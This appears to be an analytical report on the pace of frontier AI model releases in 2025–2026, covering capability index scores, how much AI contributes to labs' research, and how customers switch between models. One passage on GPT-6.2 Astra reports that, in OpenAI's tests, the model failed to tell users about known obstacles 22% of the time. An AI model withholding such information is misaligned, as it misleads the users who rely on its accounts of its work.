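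More frequent releases can make progress look faster. Suppose a lab's internal models improve by one point a month, but it releases only one a year. Just before each release, the public model is 12 points behind the internal one. If the lab switches to monthly releases, the public catches up quickly and progress seems to accelerate, although the pace of research hasn't changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for this by drawing straight lines between record-setting models, and still found a speed-up in three of its four measures. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The critical essay suggests that the speed-up in both the ECI and METR's time horizons may come from a shared flaw.

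Combining Epoch AI's scores with Segreto's count of flagships from seven labs shows how much each flagship added on average.

| Period | Rise in the best ECI score | Flagships | Points per flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, after GPT-4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 2024 | 16.5 | 12 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | 12.4 | 24 | 0.5 |
| First half of 2026 | 7.4 | 23 | 0.3 |

From 2024 to the middle of 2026, the best score rose by between 12 and 17 points a year, with no upward trend. Over the same period, flagship releases rose from 12 a year to an annual rate of 46, so the gain per flagship fell by about three-quarters. The 2024 gain includes a one-time jump from the first reasoning models, but the gain per flagship fell again between 2025 and 2026, when there was no such jump.

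If the frontier rises by G points and labs release N flagships in a year, the average gain per release is G/N. In the next table, progress stays at 14 points a year and only the number of releases changes. The last column applies the ECI formula to a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, starting from a model that scores 50%.

| Releases a year | Days between releases | Points per release | Next model's expected score |
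|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 12 | 30 | 1.2 | 56% |
| 24 | 15 | 0.6 | 53% |
| 46 | 8 | 0.3 | 52% |

With 46 releases a year, the typical improvement is too small for most users to notice and smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. For recent leading models, Epoch AI's 90% range extends about three points on either side of the estimate.

These averages divide the frontier's progress among all flagship models, but most releases don't advance the frontier. Epoch AI's table includes nearly 60 models released between January and mid-August 2026, and only four set a new record. Many of the others were small models or came from labs that were catching up.

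### The record-setters

The result is different if we count only models that took the overall lead. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place for 352 days, and that the 17 leaders since have held it for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* concludes that the jumps between leaders have become more frequent but smaller.

The scores only partly support this. Across the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026, scores rose from 136.6 to 162.5, an average of 2.2 points per step, with 53 days between steps. Ordinary models had gained only 1.3 points per step, every 80 days. The largest jump was 6 points, from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Later gains have been much smaller, but they haven't shrunk steadily. The largest of them, 3.2 points, came from GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

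Some changes of leader are too close to call. In Epoch AI's analysis of data up to June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, after Epoch AI recalculated the index with new data, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Both gaps are well within the margin of error.

The frontier may have sped up again since then. METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to the website Globaia, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, on Anthropic's own version of the index. The speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 when METR added other labs' models. Epoch AI's September scores fit the lower figure, but only if the period measured ends with Fable 5 in June 2026. The record rose by 13 points a year between September 2024 and October 2025, and by 18 a year from then until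 Fable 5. No model beat Fable 5 in the next two months, so measuring up to mid-August lowers the second rate to 14.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174. Epoch AI had changed its method by then, and GPT-4's score had fallen from 126 to 122, so the 174 can't be compared directly with June's 162. If the frontier is now moving 1.4 times as fast, at about 20 points a year, and a flagship comes out every eight days, each one would add about 0.4 points on average. That is more than in the first half of 2026 but less than in 2025.

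### How much each kind adds

The kind of release is a poor guide to how much the model improved. DeepSeek's new base model, V4 Pro, scored 2.8 points higher than V3.2. The August update to V4 Pro, which added only a date to the name, scored another 5.9 points higher. The 90% ranges of the two V4 Pro scores don't overlap, so the update's improvement is probably real.

Google's Flash models also improved unevenly. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored about the same as 3.5 Flash, which had come out two months earlier. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out 23 days later and scored 3 points higher. Of the two programming models, Kimi K2.7 Code scored slightly below the general-purpose K2.6, while GPT-5.3 Codex set an overall record.

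### "Release inflation"

Xia complains of "release inflation", in which announcements have multiplied while each one has come to mean less. Companies demonstrate the same skills every time: making slides, filling in spreadsheets, writing code, producing videos and working as an agent. They then report that the new model is stronger and cheaper. Xia argues that users notice each upgrade less, and says some joked that Google was trying to complete the periodic table with its Gemini 4 names. Xia blames commercial pressure, particularly OpenAI's need to show investors that its costs are falling.

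Xia's main example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which did very well on benchmarks and got the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. But the developer Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst model launch. Browne asked the model to rewrite a compiler, a program that translates code, in another programming language. It spent seven days mostly making the code smaller and left the compiler 56% slower. Browne then told it to focus on speed, and it made no useful progress in four more days. In OpenAI's own tests, the model failed to tell users about known obstacles 22% of the time, twice as often as its predecessor.

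One developer's project isn't enough to judge a model, but Epoch AI also found a gap between benchmarks and useful work. *Our latest work* reports a test of six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

The case for small releases is that their gains add up. Anthropic updated Opus four times between November 2025 and July 2026, adding 5.0, 1.0, 1.8 and 3.9 points. Someone who switched each time might have found the second and third updates disappointing, but the total gain was 11.6 points, well outside the margin of error. Frequent releases also get improvements to users sooner. If a lab's models improve steadily by 14 points a year and it releases one every 180 days, the public version is on average 3.5 points behind the lab's best. With a release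 every 30 days, it is 0.6 points behind.

Cheaper versions have a benefit that the frontier score doesn't capture. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156.2 in July 2026, matching the record GPT-5.3 Codex set in February. The mtslive newsletter *7/9* lists Luna at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers seem to value the lower prices. *Nobody Wants Anthropic’s Best AI Model Anymore* (Landymore, 2026) reported in August that spending on Anthropic's flagship was levelling off because cheaper models were good enough for much of the work.

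A small improvement can also matter a lot if it makes a job possible for the first time. In Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?*, a software developer in Bengaluru describes planning projects that needed five engineers for six months, and says that two model releases later, one or two people might be able to do the same work.

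## What lets labs build models faster?

Most releases reuse work that a lab has already done. Further post-training of an existing base model can take only weeks. OpenAI turned GPT-6.1 Astra into GPT-6.2 Astra in about a month. A new base model still takes months. According to ifeng, Google began pre-training Gemini 4 in July 2026 and called it its most ambitious run so far. Customers got the Gemini 4 models in the autumn. Better algorithms and distillation also reduce the computing needed for each release, and AI systems do a growing share of the research.

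### Getting more from each training run

Labs can post-train an existing model again instead of paying for another pre-training run, and the gains can still be large, as they were with DeepSeek's R1 and August 2026 update to V4 Pro.

Labs began to rely more on reinforcement learning in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the ECI began to grow faster at roughly the same time. The timing is closer for METR's time horizon, which began to grow 40% faster in October 2024, a month after the first reasoning model came out.

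Algorithms have also improved. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training a model to a given level of performance takes about a third as much compute each year as the year before, thanks to changes such as better network designs. At that rate, a run that takes 60 days now would take 20 days next year on the same chips, and about a week the year after. Labs can also use the saved compute to train a stronger model. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for V4 Pro as it had 16 months earlier for V3. If its algorithms improved at Epoch AI's average rate, they became 3^(16/12), or about 4.3, times as efficient, so matching V4 Pro's training run with V3's methods would have taken about 13 times V3's compute.

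Software that uses more of each chip's capacity also helps. *Plotting AI model release cadence* cites FlashAttention-4, a program that speeds up one of the main calculations in a language model. In March 2026 it reached 71% utilisation on Nvidia's B200 chip.

In distillation, small models learn from answers that a larger model has already produced, so a lab does not have to repeat the trial and error of reinforcement learning for every size of model. Labs rarely say which of their commercial models they distilled, which makes the effect on the release rate hard to measure.

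All of this helps explain how labs can release so many models. But algorithms that improve at a steady threefold a year can't by themselves make progress speed up. AI research assistants could, because they get better with each generation of models.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published measures of how much AI contributes to their research and development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its AI research and development Claude models do. Anthropic compiles the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It grades the work on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement.

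Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines the intermediate levels that matter most. At AL3, "collaborates", AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no work at AL5, where a system would identify a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy the solution without help.

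The 26% alone implies a modest speed-up. If Claude fully takes over 26 days of a project that would take its staff 100 days, the staff finish in 74 days. That is 1.35 times as fast, or less if they spend time supervising Claude. Any larger speed-up has to come from the work on which Claude collaborates.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures the total running time of the company's coding agents in eight-hour workdays. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been shorter than the staff's working time. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

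A researcher who keeps four agents running all day adds four agent-workdays to the total, whether or not the results are good. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* likewise says that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and is a poor guide to how many researchers they could replace. The figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, which is a share of the work, not a number of hours.

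OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These systems still need a lot of direction. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown a great deal, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

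### Coding, running experiments and choosing them

Coding is the task AI has taken over most completely. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

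Claude has also become much better at running experiments towards a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to speed up the code without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast.

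In a harder test, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method worked less well on full-size models.

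Models' skill at deciding what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real work sessions when a colleague had taken a detour. They showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 to the human's choice 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. The models had an advantage because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

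In June 2026 Anthropic said people still had the advantage in research taste, meaning the ability to decide which problems are worth solving, which results to believe and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic argues that its work would keep speeding up even if Claude never acquired that judgement, because researchers make most progress incrementally, by scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it.

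### From faster work to faster progress

Speeding up one part of a job moves the delay to another part, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic's engineers already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and its staff have more ideas than they can pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time.

Based on the eightfold increase in code, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. This is a personal opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

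A simple model shows how much depends on that assumption. In a form economists often use, output is C^a × W^(1−a), where C is the amount of code, W is all other work, and a is the importance of code. If a is 1/3 and W stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If Claude needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output rises to only about 1.6 times its earlier level.

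People's estimates of how much faster they work with AI vary widely. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research staff estimated their output with Mythos Preview, and the median was about four times what they could do without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, is more sceptical. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it points out that people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which raises output more than progress.

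A survey that METR (2026) published in May found smaller gains. Participants typically said that AI tools made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable and let them work 3 times as fast. When asked the same question about three dates, they estimated that the tools made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

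Controlled trials would be more reliable than surveys, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) reported in February that many developers were refusing to join its latest trial because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the trial underestimate AI's benefit. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

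The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study that found Anthropic's scores rising faster on its own version of the ECI. METR estimated from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

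METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI but considers that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then at that share it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. Most of the help comes from Claude assisting people, and little from projects it completes alone.

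In an informal Slack poll, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave the poll little weight because they had answered quickly and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR also warns that its main measure may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

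Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help rivals move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

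The result surprised some well-informed people. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace, though thezvi adds that someone looking only at the company's public models could still argue this.

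### Does it show in the release dates?

In June 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, proposed a way for outsiders to test whether AI is improving itself. Mollick argued that if AI can do this even in a very limited way, labs that benefit should release models, harnesses and other products more and more often. Mollick saw this happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

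*Plotting AI model release cadence*, which the website SwiftAlerts published the next day, tested the claim. SwiftAlerts counted each distinct, publicly available frontier or flagship model and each major version from five labs since the start of 2023, but left out point releases and minor checkpoints. Its yearly rate was the number of releases in the latest four quarters.

| Lab | Releases, start of 2023 to June 2026 | Yearly rate, second quarter of 2026 | Trend, according to SwiftAlerts |
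|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 | Rate roughly tripled |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 | Rate more than doubled |
| Google | 8 | 4 | Flat until a burst in 2026 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 | In decline after April 2025 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 | Steady |

On these figures Mollick was right, but they are less reliable than they look because the zero for Meta is a mistake. SwiftAlerts wrote that Meta had shipped no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Meta had ended that year-long gap by launching Muse Spark in April 2026, two months before the June test. Its yearly rate should therefore have been at least 1. News Anyway reported in July that Meta had been releasing products quickly since that launch, including Muse Spark 1.1, the first Muse model it charged for.

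The counting rule is also hard to apply consistently. SwiftAlerts says it excludes point releases, yet it counts GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic and OpenAI release many such updates, so a stricter rule would lower their totals and probably flatten their curves. Sullivan found that the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company in 2026.

These labs release so few models that the increases could be luck. Anthropic's rate rose from about 2 a year to 6. If eight releases fell at random across two equal periods, at least six would land in the later one about 14% of the time. For OpenAI's rise, from about 2 to 5, the chance is about 23%. Among five labs, the chance that at least two would show rises like these by luck is roughly one in five. Labs don't release models at random, so these are only rough estimates, but they're too high to rule out luck from the chart.

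Evidence outside the chart counts against the word "only". Google released four models a year, close to OpenAI's five, and has since released the Gemini 4 range. SwiftAlerts left out Zhipu and Moonshot, which both sharply cut the time between their releases.

Mollick's supporters could reply that these labs may use AI too. Programmers outside Anthropic and OpenAI can pay for the two companies' coding agents, though not their strongest internal models, so some of the benefit should spread. If so, release dates can't show which labs have self-improving AI, because a lab that buys its tools from a rival could speed up as well.

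### Money, staff or a choice to release more often

SwiftAlerts concedes that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same curves. Its explanation is that each release improves the tools used to build the next. It cites two other developments as support, but neither helps much. One is FlashAttention, which anyone can use, so it can't explain why two labs pulled ahead of the rest. The other is that two prominent researchers, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper, joined OpenAI and Anthropic in June. That may only mean that the fast labs can hire the best people, which is a rival explanation.

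Money buys chips for training and experiments. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Mythos Preview scored so well because it was larger than Anthropic's Opus models, in which case the jump might not last. Benjamin Todd similarly wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

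Both pieces relied on public information, but METR had access to Anthropic's compute records and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1, a model from its top line, on most tasks, which is hard to explain by size alone. Money may still have paid for more experiments.

Progress per researcher should separate the effect of hiring from the effect of AI. If the number of researchers doubles and each contributes as much as before, AI has added nothing. METR examined Anthropic's staff numbers, but that part of the evidence isn't public, and no outside assessor has published a comparable study of OpenAI or Google.

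A lab can release models more often without improving its internal models any faster. In the first half of 2026, the seven labs Segreto tracks released flagships at nearly four times the 2024 rate, while METR's central estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is twofold and its highest is threefold. Labs are therefore probably making faster progress but also dividing it into smaller releases, which seems to explain a large part of the increase across the industry.

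Comparing when labs finish training models with when they release them would directly test whether labs are only splitting one slow line of research into more releases. METR has some of these dates for Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. That is close to one a month, so splitting up slow research doesn't fully explain Anthropic's frequent releases.

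Anthropic's models began to improve faster around October 2025, but Claude was still leading less than 1% of the research in February 2026. METR therefore thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If that is right, Anthropic's progress should keep speeding up as Claude's share rises, even when hiring and spending grow no faster than before. If progress instead tracks growth in chips and staff, money is the better explanation.

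An experiment would be more convincing than any trend. For three months, a lab could give its newest internal model to a random half of its research teams and the previous one to the rest. Both groups would still have AI, so this might avoid the refusals to work without it that spoiled METR's trial.

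## Why do labs release so often, and can customers keep up?

Faster research gives a lab more to release, but the lab still decides when to release it and in how many pieces. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Tuesday, Meta and Google released updates on Wednesday, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday. According to ifeng, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that all the labs were speeding up, partly because everyone had come back from summer holidays. The outsiders CNBC interviewed thought competition for customers and investors was a bigger reason.

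### What labs gain from frequent releases

Ahmed Abbasi, a professor at the University of Notre Dame's business school, told CNBC that the labs are fighting over customers' budgets and keep reminding programmers that they are moving at least as fast as their rivals. The research firm Gartner expects the world to spend $2.59 trillion on AI in 2026, 47% more than in 2025. More than half of that will go to infrastructure, so the labs are competing for a much smaller sum.

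Customers can move their money quickly. Vercel, an American cloud company, runs AI Gateway, which lets programmers use many labs' models through one connection. Anthropic's share of spending on it was 64% in August, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. In Vercel's November report it was about 32%, according to Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. OpenAI's share had risen from about 9% in December to nearly 15%, so companies other than OpenAI must have picked up most of what Anthropic lost.

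Labs also release models in response to their rivals. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red", an eight-week effort to focus OpenAI's staff on its main products and hold off Google (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race*, 2025). By the following spring Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses, and OpenAI was closing the gap with GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026).

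Abbasi thinks it was no coincidence that so many labs released models in the same week of September. Noah Faro, head of technology at the financial AI start-up Farsight, told CNBC that a lab might learn of a rival's launch in advance through industry gossip or a sudden shortage of computing, since the labs all rent from the same few cloud providers.

It is less clear that a launch takes users away from rivals. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* (Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that every major launch it tracked coincided with growth in the whole market. ChatGPT and Claude each gained users when the other's maker released a model. The "QuitGPT" episode, which sent Claude to the top of the App Store, also came with growth in the whole category, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026). But in a market that is growing most of the time, almost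 any launch will coincide with growth. Cohen and colleagues also count users, who can easily keep two chatbots, whereas a company can't spend the same money with two labs.

Labs also release models to cut prices. On 22 September OpenAI halved prices with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, according to ifeng, and Anthropic released its cheaper Opus 5.5 the same day. Campbell (2026) remarked in *Anthropic and OpenAI announce more powerful (and cheaper) AI models* that the labs were supposed to be slowing down. Arnal Dayaratna, an analyst at the research firm IDC, attributes the faster releases to pressure from open-weight developers and a better understanding of what customers want. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway rose from 13% in April to 56% in August, so the pressure is real, at least among Vercel's customers. Dayaratna told Sullivan it was doubtful that self-improving AI was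 having much effect yet.

Frequent releases may also reassure investors. Arun Chandrasekaran, an AI analyst at Gartner, told Sullivan that labs time releases to protect market share, win business customers or shape investors' expectations. Steady releases suggest that a lab works quickly and is giving customers more for their money. OpenAI confirmed in June that it had filed confidentially to list its shares, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Latest Research*, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

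These accounts are plausible, but they come from analysts and customers. Altman, the only lab chief among those quoted, mentioned the holidays.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's listing

It is hard to infer a lab's motive from a release date. For example, OpenAI released the delayed GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November instead of in October, and Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq three days later.

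Xia infers that OpenAI rushed the model out to undercut Anthropic just before investors put a value on it. OpenAI advertised an average cost of $2.89 per task, about 5% of the cost with Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the press called the launch a cost raid on Anthropic.

The dates also fit other explanations. If the October plan had held, the model would have come out weeks before the listing, and the November date depended partly on how long the repairs took. OpenAI released 14 models in the first 46 weeks of 2026, some of them on the same day, so the chance of at least one launch in any given week was about one in four or five. Google and Alibaba also released models in the same week as this one.

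OpenAI's emphasis on cost is slightly better evidence, because the company could choose what to advertise. But it had been cutting prices since September, and cheaper models appeal to customers as much as they worry a rival's shareholders.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have rushed out Fable 5.2 for investors, although it released the model on 9 November, less than two weeks before its own listing. By then it had gone longer than usual without a new flagship.

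### How quickly customers switch

Some customers find the pace tiring. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the cloud start-up Runpod, told CNBC that "model fatigue" had become a real problem and that companies felt they had to keep making noise. Business buyers now spend a lot of time and money comparing prices and abilities. Axios warned that buyers who choose wrong could spend millions of dollars on a model that is out of date by the end of the quarter.

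Vercel's data suggest that many programmers switch anyway. In its November report, more than half of requests to language models went to models less than two months old, up from fewer than three in ten. A model's use peaked within a month of release, and its share of traffic took about six weeks to fall by half. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) also reported the six-week figure.

According to Clubic, three in four of the teams using a model at its peak had moved to another within a month. That means halving every two weeks, which seems faster than Vercel's six-week half-life. Vercel may be counting the six weeks from the release date, with four weeks to reach the peak and two more to fall by half. Or the teams that stay may send more traffic than the teams that leave. Even if the six weeks start at the peak, a model would keep only a little over a fifth of its peak share three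 months later.

Four in five teams that switched models chose a newer one, and six in ten moved to a different lab. By September, nearly 17% of users were using models less than two weeks old, according to Infobae's *Los modelos de IA ahora tienen una vida media de solo 6 semanas* (2026).

Vercel's customers are not typical, though. Clubic points out that people use AI Gateway because it makes switching easy. To change models, a programmer only has to edit the model's name in the code, according to Vercel's *How Do I Switch Models Without Rewriting My App?*. Many customers also use several models at once, so moving work between them takes little commitment. The heaviest users spread their work over more than 30 models on average, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls* reported that three in four of the larger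 teams changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in July.

Old models last longer in other data. Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of customers in its first month. But in March 2026, 19% were still using its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, and 22% were using GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, according to Claw Times. Datadog counts every company that uses a model, even for a single task, so its figures will fall more slowly than Vercel's share of requests. Even on AI Gateway, 20% of paying teams were using Claude Haiku 4.5 in the autumn, almost as many as were using its replacement, Haiku 5.5.

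Some people, at the other extreme, never choose a model. ITPro's *We need to stop caring about AI model releases* observes that many office workers who use Microsoft Copilot or Google's Gemini could name the model family behind it but not the version. Their supplier switches models for them, so they may not notice a new release.

### New models are often not the best ones

Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, calculated that 84% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models below the state of the art. This seems to contradict Vercel's figures, since customers who rush to each new model would be expected to send more of their traffic to the frontier.

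The figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Tunguz looked at the most-used models on OpenRouter each week between November 2025 and May 2026, and counted a model as state of the art if it scored within 10% of that week's best on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Vercel looked at models' age, and many new models are small, cheap and far behind the leader. A company might sort customer emails with the cheapest model that does the job, and replace it every six weeks with a newer cheap one. All its requests would then go to models less than two months old, even though it never used a frontier model.

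Price explains much of the appeal. In the week of 10 August, six models carried 80% of the traffic in Tunguz's sample. On average they scored 77% as high as the best model, and they cost about $0.50 per million tokens, compared with $20 for Claude Fable 5. Token counts also give a lot of weight to bulk work on cheap models. On AI Gateway, open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens in August but accounted for only 14% of the spending.

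OpenRouter's customers aren't typical either. Tunguz notes that the data exclude everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, who probably account for much of the frontier traffic. Weaker models therefore likely handle less than 84% of work across the whole market, though nobody has published a figure for it.

Tunguz expected each new state-of-the-art model to win less business than the one before, because cheaper models were becoming good enough. Fable 5 fitted that prediction. Two months after its release, Fable 5 had stalled at 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic, according to data from the payments company Ramp in Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). However, a US government order had taken it offline for 19 days of that time. On AI Gateway, its share of all spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, after Anthropic released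 Opus 5 at about half the price per token. Nine in ten teams using Fable 5 cut back, and they switched to Opus 5 more than to any other model. By releasing a cheaper model, Anthropic kept many customers who might have gone elsewhere.

GPT-6 Astra did better than Tunguz's prediction would suggest, so customers will evidently still pay for a top model when they think it is worth the price. It cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but within two days of its launch it accounted for a third of AI Gateway spending on OpenAI's models. In its first 12 days it took 7.7% of all AI Gateway spending, while Fable 5.1, launched two days earlier at the same price, took 3.7% over the same period.

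### Do newer models get more work done?

Whether an upgrade is worth the trouble depends on how much it helps with real work. The order that took Fable 5 offline made it possible to check this. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studied programmers who lost access to the model on 12 June and got it back on 1 July. Most switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark.

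Hua, a researcher at Harvard, followed public projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Programmers there propose changes by opening pull requests, and someone merges the ones they want to add to the project. Claude Code usually leaves a note in the pull request with the name of the model that helped write it. Hua used these notes to find 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the order, and 8,908 others who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5.

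The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua compared each Fable 5 user's merge rate with and without the model, then subtracted the change among the other developers over the same dates. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday, and accounts for some developers always having more of their work accepted than others. The method assumes that, without the model, both groups' merge rates would have changed by the same amount.

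Hua then looked at ordinary upgrades of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models in 2026, comparing developers' work in the week before and the week after they switched. The main analysis covered five upgrades, 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests. The table's last column gives the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data.

| Outcome | Change with the stronger model | Range |
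|---|---|---|
| Merged within seven days, with access to Fable 5 | +1.4 percentage points | −1.4 to +4.3 |
| Merged within seven days, after an upgrade | −0.9 percentage points | −1.9 to +0.2 |
| Pull requests merged per week, after an upgrade | +2.4% | −4.9% to +10.2% |
| Pull requests that failed an automatic check, after an upgrade | +0.3 percentage points | −1.4 to +2.0 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Losing Fable 5 didn't slow its users down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests per day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

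The measure has a serious weakness, which Hua examined. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait was under half an hour. A merge under those conditions shows that the author was satisfied, which is a low standard. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the rate could rise by only about 7 points.

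Two other things could hide a gain. When Fable 5 returned, its former users named it in only 27% of their pull requests, down from 82% in its first three days, which dilutes the comparison. Hua's estimate for a pull request that used Fable 5 is higher, at +2.7 points, but still not significant. Developers could also use a stronger model to attempt harder changes, which the merge rate wouldn't measure, although Hua found little change in the type of work they did.

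So the study doesn't rule out that stronger models help with difficult programming. But it suggests that people doing routine work lose little by skipping a release, and the low rate of return to Fable 5 suggests that many of these developers already thought so.

### The cost of switching

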